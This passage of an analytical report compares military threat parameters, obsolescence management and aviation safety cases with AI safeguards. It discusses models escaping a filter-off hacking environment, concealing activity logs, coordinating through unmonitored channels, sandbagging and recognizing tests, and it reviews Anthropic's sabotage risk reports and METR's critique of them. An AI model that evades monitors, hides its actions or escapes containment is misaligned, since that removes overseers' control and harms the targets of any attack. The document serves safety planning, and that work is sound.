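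There is little public evidence on how well the parameters work, partly because the values are usually secret, and the evidence that exists is mixed. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) found that the department had training and certifications for acquisition and intelligence staff, but no certifications for some of the people who bring threat information to weapons programs. This finding identifies a staffing weakness but does not show whether programs responded to warnings. The complaint about decades-old requirements came years after the department adopted the parameters, which suggests that they have not solved the problem. The Army also ran FARA under this system and canceled the helicopter only after two years of war in Ukraine.

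A correct estimate also has to reach the people who run the tests. An older GAO report found that 35 of the 46 simulators it examined, which imitated enemy systems for weapons tests and pilot training, differed substantially from the intelligence estimates. Computer models can have the same fault. According to GAO (1987), the Army used one in a 1977 study of the Sergeant York's cost and effectiveness and again in a 1984 update, two years after approving production. GAO found little evidence that anyone had checked the results against field tests or real battles.

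These findings suggest that critical parameters more reliably get a change noticed than acted on. An AI version should therefore specify the response to a change as carefully as the parameter's value.

### An AI counterpart

Consider an isolated environment for hacking tests with the safety filters off, like the one OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026. The safeguard is the isolation, and it depends on the models being unable to defeat it. A developer could write down three capabilities that would show this assumption was failing. The values here are only illustrative:

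| Capability | Value that forces a reassessment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The model completes two of the four steps needed to leave a copy of the environment, in any of 600 attempts | It may soon complete all four |
| Concealment | The model alters its activity log without detection in more than 5% of staged attempts | Staff may not learn of an escape in time |
| Coordination | Ten copies complete a shared task through a channel that the monitors do not read | Limits designed for one agent may not hold for a group |

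The first value is deliberately low. If a model fully escapes once in 200 attempts on average, 600 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one escape. Even at that rate, 700 agents making one attempt each would produce three or four escapes, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing for much rarer escapes would take far more attempts, so it is more practical to react when a model gets halfway.

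The watcher could be a named evaluator at an outside organization, with a deputy for absences. This person would test every new model version before it enters the environment, rather than rely on the developer's results. The Sergeant York shows why the evaluator should be independent. After the 1985 operational tests, the Army concluded that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it was replacing. The Pentagon's test director, who did not work for the Army, found only a marginal improvement over other available weapons and judged the gun ineffective in its mission. Weinberger accepted the director's view.

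If a model crosses any of the three values, the developer must stop testing it with the filters off that same day. Within ten working days, the developer and the watcher write down which assumption failed and what would restore it. Testing resumes only after the model crosses none of the values in an improved environment and the watcher signs the result. If nobody makes a decision, the tests stay suspended.

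That default is the most important part. The Sergeant York's production options were tied to calendar dates rather than test results, and the Army would lose their fixed prices if it waited. GAO found that this put pressure on officials to go ahead on schedule despite serious technical problems. In the AI example, delay also hurts the developer, but continuing requires a signature, so the developer is under pressure to fix the environment.

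It is unclear whether the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May 2026 would have crossed one of these values. But under the rule, a particular person would have been responsible for finding out and could have kept the tests suspended in the meantime.

A low value causes false alarms. A model might complete two steps by luck, and the developer would lose a couple of weeks. That delay is reasonable when the filters are off, but it would be too long for an ordinary customer-service product, where the same approach would need fewer parameters and higher values.

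### Where the comparison fails

In AI, the capability that defeats a safeguard may belong to the system the safeguard is meant to control. A developer that improves its coding agent may also be improving the agent's ability to get around monitoring, whereas the US Army's work did not affect the range of Soviet missiles. An army also gains nothing when an enemy's missiles improve, but a developer earns money from a more capable model, so it has a reason not to find that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

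This also gives AI regulators options that no army has. A regulator can tell a developer to hold back a model until the safeguard can handle it. The United States had to change its own weapons or accept the risk, because it could not order the Soviet Union to reduce the range of its missiles. The developer also knows when the next model is coming and can test it directly, while intelligence agencies had to infer what Soviet helicopters could do from reports of a distant war. The military comparison fits better when the threat comes from someone else's model, such as one that criminals have downloaded and modified. The defender can't recall that model and may first learn of its abilities from an attack.

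The Soviet fleet grew from about 200 attack helicopters to 1,300 in ten years, doubling every 3.7 years. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about ten times as fast. The two measures are not really comparable, but an annual threat report that would have been adequate for helicopters is too slow for AI models. The Soviet Union also had to build each helicopter and train its crew. Every copy of a new AI model has the new abilities on the day of release, so testing has to come before each release.

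A missile's range is also easier to state than an AI capability. The Army and the Pentagon disagreed about whether Soviet pilots could hit anything from six kilometers, but both knew what six kilometers meant. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a model has completed a step of an escape, especially if it had a hint or found a shortcut. A model may also underperform because it recognized the test. A value for an AI capability therefore needs to come with a written test procedure.

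## How do armed forces keep long-lived systems current?

Military systems often outlast the supply of their parts. The Pentagon plans a 77-year life cycle for the F-35 fighter, while a manufacturer may stop selling a computer chip after a few years. Armed forces handle this through obsolescence management (foreseeing and dealing with the loss of parts, software and suppliers) and technology refresh (the planned replacement of ageing components). Small, regular refreshes greatly improved American submarine sonar, but one large refresh of the F-35 left the program with 174 new jets that could not be used in combat. In both programs upgrades outpaced testing, and the same could easily happen with AI safeguards.

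### Watching for parts that are about to disappear

The US military calls the problem diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages (DMSMS). The Defense Standardization Program Office's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* defines it as the loss, or impending loss, of manufacturers or suppliers. The term also covers software, so it applies when a company stops supporting a program.

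The Defense Standardization Program Office publishes a guidebook called SD-22, which it last updated in January 2026. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine's *What's New at DAU* (2026), the update only revised the description of the management plan and added advice on equipment sold to foreign militaries. The office had already described the basic method in 2012 as five steps: prepare, identify, assess, analyze and implement. Later guidance added strategic planning, which runs alongside the other five.

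Suppose a radar depends on a processor chip, and the chip's maker announces that production will end in a year:

| Step | What the program office does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Before any announcement, it appoints a team, sets a budget and gets the parts list from the contractor |
| Identify | It checks the list against suppliers' notices and finds the chip |
| Assess | It has 300 spares and uses 100 a year, so the stock will last three years |
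| Analyze | It compares the cost of a lifetime stock, a substitute chip and a new circuit board |
| Implement | It pays for the best option, tests it and installs it |
| Strategize | It looks for other parts on the same board that will soon disappear, so that one redesign can replace them all |

The three years of stock are equivalent to a validity window. If a new circuit board takes two years to design and test, the office has one year to decide. The assessment also covers whether to replace the chip, the board or the whole radar, which the Department of Defense calls the level of a resolution.

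The list of parts matters because nobody can watch for the loss of a component they don't know they have. The Defense Standardization Program Office's *SD-22* (2016) therefore breaks identification into several tasks, including deciding which systems to watch first, buying monitoring tools and collecting data on each item.

### When is it cheapest to redesign?

A program can often choose between redesigning now and buying enough old parts to put the redesign off. G. Porter proposed a simple model of this choice in a 1998 white paper for Boeing, and Peter Sandborn, an engineer at the University of Maryland, later developed it. If the program redesigns in year *Y*, the total cost in today's money is

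C(Y) = P × N(Y) + R / (1 + d)^Y

where *P* is the price of a part, *N(Y)* is the number of parts needed until year *Y*, *R* is the cost of the redesign and *d* is the discount rate. The program buys all the parts today, before production ends, so their cost is not discounted.

If the system uses $0.2 million of parts a year, a redesign costs $5 million and the discount rate is 7%, the costs in millions of dollars are:

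| Year of redesign | Parts | Redesign, in today's money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.81 | 4.61 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 2.91 | 4.51 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 4.62 |
| 16 | 3.20 | 1.69 | 4.89 |

Waiting one year saves about $327,000 on the redesign and costs $200,000 in parts. The saving shrinks each year and is only $190,000 by the ninth, so the cheapest time to redesign is near year 8.

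The gain from good timing is small, however. Even the best date saves only 10% compared with redesigning now, and redesigning in any year from 5 to 11 costs within 2% of the minimum. A program can therefore schedule the redesign around other considerations, such as when the system is due for an upgrade anyway. An article in the Defense Standardization Program's journal (2021) recommends using planned refreshes to solve obsolescence problems and pay for the solutions.

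The model assumes that the old part will work as well in year 8 as it does today. This assumption is reasonable for a chip in a warehouse, but an AI safeguard can stop working while it is still installed and undamaged, because the AI systems it has to control have improved. A version of the model for AI safety needs a third term for the expected loss while the developer waits.

Even a modest expected loss from keeping the old part can justify redesigning it sooner. In the example, the first year of waiting gains $127,000, so waiting makes no sense if the old part adds more than that to the expected loss each year. A 1% annual chance of a $20 million accident adds $200,000. A much smaller loss also matters if it grows quickly. If it starts at a rate of $10,000 a year and doubles every 4.3 months, as the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doing, the cheapest time to redesign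 is after about 15 months instead of nearly eight years.

Nobody knows whether risk doubles at that rate, and no one has a trustworthy figure for the probability of a catastrophe or the loss it would cause. It would be more practical to set the latest acceptable date from the validity window and use the cost model only to choose among earlier dates.

### Submarine sonar

In the mid-1990s foreign submarines became much quieter, and the US Navy was about to lose its advantage in hearing them. Its sonar still worked as designed but was no longer good enough, so this case is a closer parallel to an AI safeguard than a discontinued chip is. The Navy could not afford to develop a replacement in the usual way. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006) describes the program the Navy created instead (COTS stands for "commercial off-the-shelf").

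The Navy kept the existing sonar arrays and replaced the custom-built computers behind them with commercial ones. Engineers put a standard layer between the software and the hardware so they could change either without changing the other. The program then produced new software every year and new processors every two years. Each submarine received new software about every two years and new processors about every four.

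Companies, government laboratories and universities competed to supply the improvements, and the Navy tested their work on sonar recordings from real encounters at sea. By the 2000 version of the software, the average detection rate for operators using a towed array had risen from 23% to 87%, while false alarms had fallen by about 40%. The commercial processors were also small enough for the Navy to keep spares running in the cabinet. If a module failed at sea, the crew could switch to a spare without opening the cabinet.

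The evidence for the reported savings varies in quality. Preliminary Navy figures from 2006, based on ten years of data on both systems, put the life-cycle cost of the new sonar at about a fifth of the old one's. The program also claimed to have avoided $19 million in costs through interactive training, $3 million on spare parts, $2 million through a new supply arrangement and more than $1 million through electronic manuals. These smaller figures come from an unpublished briefing. "Cost avoidance" is the difference between what a program spent and what it believes it would otherwise have spent. Because the program estimates the second number itself, outsiders should treat the result with caution. The life-cycle comparison is better evidence, although part of that saving must come from the falling price of commercial computers.

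The Navy updated its submarine sonar faster than it could test it. In *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Insertion*, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reported in 2007 that 12 submarines had the 2004 software and six had the 2005 version, although operational testing was incomplete. The Navy was installing the 2006 version on four more while still writing the requirements for that version. The office also reported that the Navy's own testers had found the under-ice sonar effective but unreliable and had advised crews not to use it in shallow water under pack ice until its reliability improved.

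Three years later, DOT&E thought the updates seemed to help but had too little data to measure the gain. In its preliminary analysis, the 2007 version performed about as well as earlier ones. So measurements support the large early improvement, at least on recordings, but there is much less evidence that each later update made crews better at their jobs.

Updating less often did not solve the problem. By 2022 the Navy was updating the software every two years, but DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* reports that the Navy had completed only part of a laboratory test of two versions, which it had begun installing in August 2019 and November 2020. The Navy canceled a sea trial because the submarine was needed for a higher-priority job, and a cybersecurity test because the software was not ready. The testers did not have enough data for even a preliminary assessment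 of either version. The program lacked submarines to test on, and a longer update cycle does not make more of them available.

### The F-35's Technology Refresh 3

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the F-35 a new main computer, memory, cockpit displays and software. The military needs it for Block 4, a package of new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost of TR-3 at $1.9 billion and its delay at about three years. Block 4 is more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, even though the program has removed some planned features.

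The new computer's design was immature, so its supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. The software was unstable, and test pilots found that it did not start reliably. But Lockheed Martin was already building jets with the new hardware. The military stopped accepting them in July 2023, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025).

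A year later, more than 100 finished jets could have ended up parked at the factory. The program decided this was too risky and began accepting them with a reduced version of the software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* explains that Lockheed had stabilized it by disabling some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 jets that were fit only for uses such as training, and was withholding about $5 million in payment for each. Lockheed delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. TR-3 was the main cause, though parts shortages contributed.

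The contract gave Lockheed little reason to deliver on time. On earlier production lots, it could deliver jets up to 60 days late and still earn part of its bonus for on-time delivery. When it became clear that Lockheed would miss most of the bonus on later lots, the program redirected over $200 million of that money to software laboratories, repairs and test equipment.

The refresh also affected the older jets. The developers had converted most of their test aircraft to TR-3, which left few for testing the software that nearly all the jets in service still used. They had planned three iterations of the last software version for these jets and needed at least thirteen. In fiscal year 2025 testers wrote 17 reports of deficiencies in that version, many in functions that had worked before. DOT&E considers this a sign of inadequate regression testing (repeating old tests after a change to check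 that nothing else broke).

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. TR-3 explains only part of this decline. Air Force officials blamed the unfinished jets for some of the 2025 drop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

The two programs differed most in what happened when an upgrade was not ready. A submarine could keep its existing sonar software until the next opportunity. The F-35 production line had already switched to hardware that the old software could not run on, so the military could either leave new jets at the factory or accept ones that couldn't fight. The comparison is a little unfair to the F-35, because an aircraft's systems depend on each other more closely than a sonar's do and testers had more chances to find its faults. Still, a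 developer that replaces an AI safeguard should keep the old one usable until the new one has passed its tests.

### Modular interfaces and retesting

The Navy could update its sonar piece by piece because the pieces connected through fixed interfaces. The Pentagon calls this a modular open systems approach. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) compares it to household appliances, which work in any home because they fit the same wall socket. A new supplier can replace one component of a weapon if the replacement fits the standard connections. US law requires new programs to use the approach as far as practicable.

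Of 20 programs that GAO examined, 14 used a modular open systems approach to at least some extent, but none had formally analyzed its costs and benefits. The approach takes extra design work at the start, and published interfaces may help an enemy find weaknesses. Standardizing every connection in a complex system is also impractical. GAO suggests concentrating on components that are likely to change or fail, or that have to work with other systems.

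Modules can also reduce retesting, since testers can concentrate on the component that changed and its connections. Boudreau argued that the sonar did not need a full end-to-end test after every update. This may be true of small changes, but it depends on the modules being independent. The faults in the older F-35 software show how a change can break functions it was not meant to affect.

An AI safeguard needs retesting when one of its parts is replaced, even if the new part uses the same interface. Suppose a monitoring model gives each of an agent's actions a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and staff review everything above 70. A newer monitor produces scores in the same format, so the developer can install it in minutes. But if the old monitor gave a typical act of sabotage 80 and the new one gives it 60, staff will no longer review it. The interface specifies the format of the scores but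 not how suspicious an action must be to get a given score, so the developer has to run the new monitor on staged sabotage and choose a new cutoff before relying on it.

The same problem arises when the agent changes but the monitor doesn't. A new agent might get lower scores for equally dangerous behavior because it describes its actions more briefly or uses a tool that is new to the monitor.

### Which parts of an AI safeguard age?

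An AI developer could keep a parts list for its safeguards, as a weapons program does for its hardware. Four kinds of component belong on it. Their lives in this table are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Component | What makes it age | Likely life | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set for dangerous capabilities | Models get near the top score, or the answers leak into their training data | 6 to 12 months | Harder, unpublished tasks |
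| Misuse classifier, which blocks dangerous requests | Attackers find wordings it misses, or the product accepts new kinds of input | Weeks to a few months | A version trained on the new attacks |
| Monitoring model | The monitored model gets better at concealment or gains new tools | 2 to 4 months, or until the next major release | A stronger monitor with a new cutoff |
| Threat model, a written account of who or what could cause harm and how | An incident or new ability reveals a route to harm that it left out | Up to a year, or until the next serious incident | A revised account, with tests for each new route |

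The estimate for test sets assumes that the hardest tasks are two doublings beyond the best model, a margin that lasts about nine months at the current rate. The estimate for monitors is based on the time between model releases, such as the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The estimate for classifiers is the least certain, because one clever attacker can defeat a classifier on its first day, while a classifier in an obscure product may go years without anyone trying to defeat it.

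For each component, the list should give the version, supplier, date of the last successful test and person responsible, and state what would force an early replacement. For example, a developer whose threat model assumed that agents act alone should have revised it as soon as news came out that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The order of replacement matters because the components depend on each other. A new threat model may require new tests, and those tests may reveal gaps in the monitor. A developer that replaces the monitor first may have to replace it again a month later. It makes sense to revise the threat model first, then the tests, and then the classifier and monitor. In an emergency, the developer should patch the failing component at once and update the others afterward.

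Some military remedies would also work well for AI safeguards. A developer can keep the previous classifier running beside the new one and go back to it if the new one fails, as submarines carry spare modules that are already switched on. It can also test each new classifier on every old attack, which would catch the kind of fault that testers found in the older F-35 software. Boudreau's case study found that frequent updates need steady funding for development, purchases and support. Safeguards will need a permanent budget for the same reason, including funds for testers and computing time.

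Stockpiling mostly does not carry over to AI models. A program can buy ten years' worth of chips, but it can't stockpile a model that runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier may withdraw it. A developer can download the files of an open-weight model and keep using it for as long as it likes, even if the supplier disappears. But the copy will still fall behind the models it has to monitor.

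The Pentagon has already had to replace an AI supplier at short notice. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. Any test or monitor the military had adjusted to Claude's behavior would need readjusting for the replacements.

### Does US military policy leave time for testing?

In January 2026 the secretary of defense ordered the military to adopt new AI models much faster. The memo from the Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department now also uses, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for a process that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and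 certification. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

The public text sets no minimum time for testing, and whether 30 days is enough depends on when the work starts. A METR time-horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks. Suppose testers spend two weeks measuring a new model's capabilities and another two checking the monitor against it. If they start on the day of release, they have two days left to fix any problem and test again. If four suppliers each release a model every two and a half months, a new one arrives about every 19 days, so a single team that needs 28 days for each will fall further behind with each release.

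The military has sometimes taken longer in practice. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that ChatGPT would soon be available for sensitive but unclassified work. It arrived on 31 August, after "months of security testing", according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The Pentagon evidently did not drop testing to meet the July date. But security testing may mean checking whether a system protects its data rather than how the model behaves.

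The memo sets the same 30-day goal for every use. That may be reasonable for a model that drafts routine documents, where a person can correct a mistake, but it is much harder to justify in combat, where the military already uses AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

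The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wants to save time by combining the tests that the contractor, the developers and the operational testers now run separately. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to greatly reduce or even eliminate these divisions and to collect useful data from the start of development. This could avoid a lot of duplication, but the operational testers would have to stay as independent as the Sergeant York's test director was.

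A bipartisan Senate bill from October would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use, commercial models*). Reports on models already in use could show that a safeguard is becoming outdated, but they would not give testers more time before a new model goes into service.

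The 30-day goal could work for low-risk uses if suppliers gave testers access before public release, most tests ran automatically, and the old model stayed in service until the new one passed. The memo's requirement for modular interfaces should make it easier to switch back to the old model. For targeting and similar uses, the 30 days should start only when the tests are complete.

Safeguards would also benefit from fast deployment, since a classifier that attackers have learned to evade needs replacing within days. But the memo's deadline applies only to models, so a unit could receive a new model within the month while still using a monitor that nobody has tested on that model.

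## When does a safety case stop being true?

A safety case becomes unsound when an assumption it depends on fails. Inquiries into two aviation disasters found that one safety case had been wrong from the start, and that a safety assessment in the other had not been updated as the design changed. Frontier AI developers have an additional problem because their case for a model's safety has often been that it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. In October 2026, METR's reviewers thought limited capability was still the main reason to believe the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

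### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that to show an AI system is safe, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. The claim holds only in a stated context, and the argument relies on assumptions that the evidence does not test.

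Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and draft replies. The agent will run on the bank's internal network, so the bank has to show that it won't break into the payments system and move money:

| Part | The bank's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not move money |
| Context | One model version, with access to email and a document search tool, for one year |
| Argument | To move money, the agent would have to break into the payments system. That is harder than any of eight hacking tasks, and the agent can't do those |
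| Evidence | The agent failed each of the eight tasks 50 times |
| Assumptions | (1) The break-in really is harder than the tasks. (2) The testers got the best performance the model can give. (3) The model was trying. (4) Nobody will give the agent new tools. (5) Most customers write in English |

If any of the first four assumptions fails, the test results no longer show that the payments system is safe. The safety case doesn't depend on the fifth, because an agent that reads Spanish badly will write poor replies but won't steal anything.

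The test results alone support a weaker claim than the bank's. After 400 failures in a row, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 0.75% (at 95% confidence). To conclude that the agent "will not" succeed, rather than that it will "rarely" succeed, the bank has to assume that the real break-in is harder than the tests. An employee could make that assumption false without changing the agent, for example by leaving a payments password in a shared folder.

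### Two failures in aviation

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, and the Royal Air Force team responsible for the aircraft had produced a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left open about 40% of the hazards it had identified and left about 30% unclassified.

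The long record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers added a second hot-air system to the aircraft from 1979 and permanent refueling equipment in 1989, so the early years of the record came from aircraft without the combination that probably caused the fire. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave considered this a missed warning.

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also dropped one of the two conditions for activating it, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

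In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten countries, found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to its MCAS software. Bad sensor readings had repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Even if Boeing had updated the figure for the stabilizer, it might still have decided that the software was safe, because it also wrongly assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

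An AI developer can easily repeat both mistakes. Each time it gives an agent a new tool or wider permissions, it increases the agent's authority as Boeing did with MCAS, even though the product keeps its name. Developers also rely on the good records of earlier models. In its case for its 2026 models, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is unlikely. This is reasonable as one argument among several, which is how Anthropic uses it. But a new training method can make a model as different from its predecessors as the later Nimrods were from the first.

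### How inability arguments weaken

Anthropic's reports since 2025 show how an inability argument weakens as models improve. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) stated that Claude Opus 4 lacked the capabilities to carry out complex sabotage reliably while avoiding detection. One of the report's three main claims was that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks. Early in 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed more narrowly that the model could not undermine tests of its own alignment. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued only that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they hide from testers.

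Anthropic's stated level of risk also rose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's first rating as very low but not negligible. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low".

| | Inability claim | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, 2025 | It can't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected | Very low but not negligible |
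| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | It can't undermine the tests of its alignment | Very low |
| Mythos 5 and an internal model, August 2026 | They are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | Low |

Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because keeping a safety case current includes weakening a claim when the evidence for it weakens. The 2025 claim about complex tasks would be hard to defend now, at least for software. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents could complete tasks that would take a person weeks. The tasks came from MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

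The simplest way for an inability argument to fail is for the model to become more capable. The argument can also fail when the model has not changed, if the tests were never good enough to support it.

#### Tests that are too easy

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran its quickest check for an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the results. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

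Three months later, the developer's own evidence played an even larger role. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests, run over ten business days, were only supplementary. The conclusion may well have been correct, but a safety case loses independent support when outside testers no longer have tasks that are hard enough for the model.

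Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4.6. In the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability. It instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of all such employees could have disagreed.

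When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the cited staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion without other evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

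So Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but its safety case was inadequate and gave Anthropic no way of knowing when the conclusion would stop being true. The absence of news reports is also evidence that may not last, because a single report could overturn it.

#### Testers who get too little out of a model

A model's test score depends on its tools, its instructions and how long it can work. Drawing out its best performance is called elicitation, and when testers do it badly, the model seems safer than it is.

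In one test in the Opus 4.6 system card, the model had to make a piece of AI software run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, but less than half that with Anthropic's standard setup, well short of the 300-fold mark. A tester with only the standard setup would have concluded that the model couldn't do 40 hours' worth of this work, and a better scaffold would have shown that conclusion to be wrong without any change to the model.

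Nobody can be sure that a better scaffold doesn't exist. A developer can leave a safety margin in case one does, but here the margin would have had to be at least a factor of two. There is no reason to think this was the largest gap anyone will find.

#### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave well, or deliberately do badly, because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This is a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

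Test recognition can undermine an alignment argument because a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in real use. It undermines an inability argument only if the model also has a reason to hide what it can do and is good enough at hiding it. Buhl and colleagues list such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, among the open problems for safety cases, along with whether testers are eliciting capabilities correctly.

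An inability argument can become circular. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to fool the tests, and then support this with the model's poor results on those tests. To avoid this, the developer needs evidence that the model can't easily influence, such as the model's performance in ordinary work or the results of training it to do as well as it can.

Anthropic accepts that this remains a weakness. Its August report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

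#### Tools and training added after release

Finally, an inability argument can fail if someone improves the model after its release. Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most improved a model's benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

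A company can limit some of these changes if it runs the model on its own servers, but none of them once it publishes the weights. For this reason, before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability level. This is a better basis for an inability argument than testing the model as released. But it shows only what OpenAI could achieve with the methods of 2025, and people can keep improving downloaded copies for years.

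### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable was Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The section on misalignment has eight main claims. Besides the one about covert capabilities, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from the remaining kinds of misalignment. It is less confident about a model that is secretly misaligned throughout, where it considers prevention only "somewhat likely".

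Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

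The review also has limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

#### The same risk with different lifetimes

Anthropic and METR agree on the current level of risk but disagree about what keeps it low, which determines how long it will stay low. Suppose two developers each face the same yearly risk that a model commits serious sabotage. Developer A relies on its model's weakness, while developer B has a stronger model and good safeguards. The probabilities are invented:

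| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model attempts serious sabotage | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it is able to carry it out | 1% | 40% |
| Chance that the safeguards miss it | 50% | 1.25% |
| Risk today (the product of the three) | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Risk once the chance of ability reaches 80% | 2% | 0.05% |

As their models improve, A's risk grows eightyfold, while B's only doubles. The comparison somewhat understates B's risk, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards. Still, A's safety case will fail much sooner. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic's position in July was closer to A's.

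We can't say when the conclusion would expire, because neither Anthropic nor METR has stated how much more capable a model would have to be before the risk stopped being low. If the margin in July was one doubling of METR's time horizon, and the horizon doubles every 131 days, the margin would have lasted until about 23 November. Two doublings would last until early April 2027. The time horizon may also be a poor measure of the ability to commit sabotage, which requires concealment as well as technical skill.

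METR's review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covers. At the same rate, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by two-thirds in that time. METR had already published its summary of Mythos 5.1, a newer model, on 1 September. The conclusion about the July models may still be true, but it is less and less informative about the models Anthropic uses.

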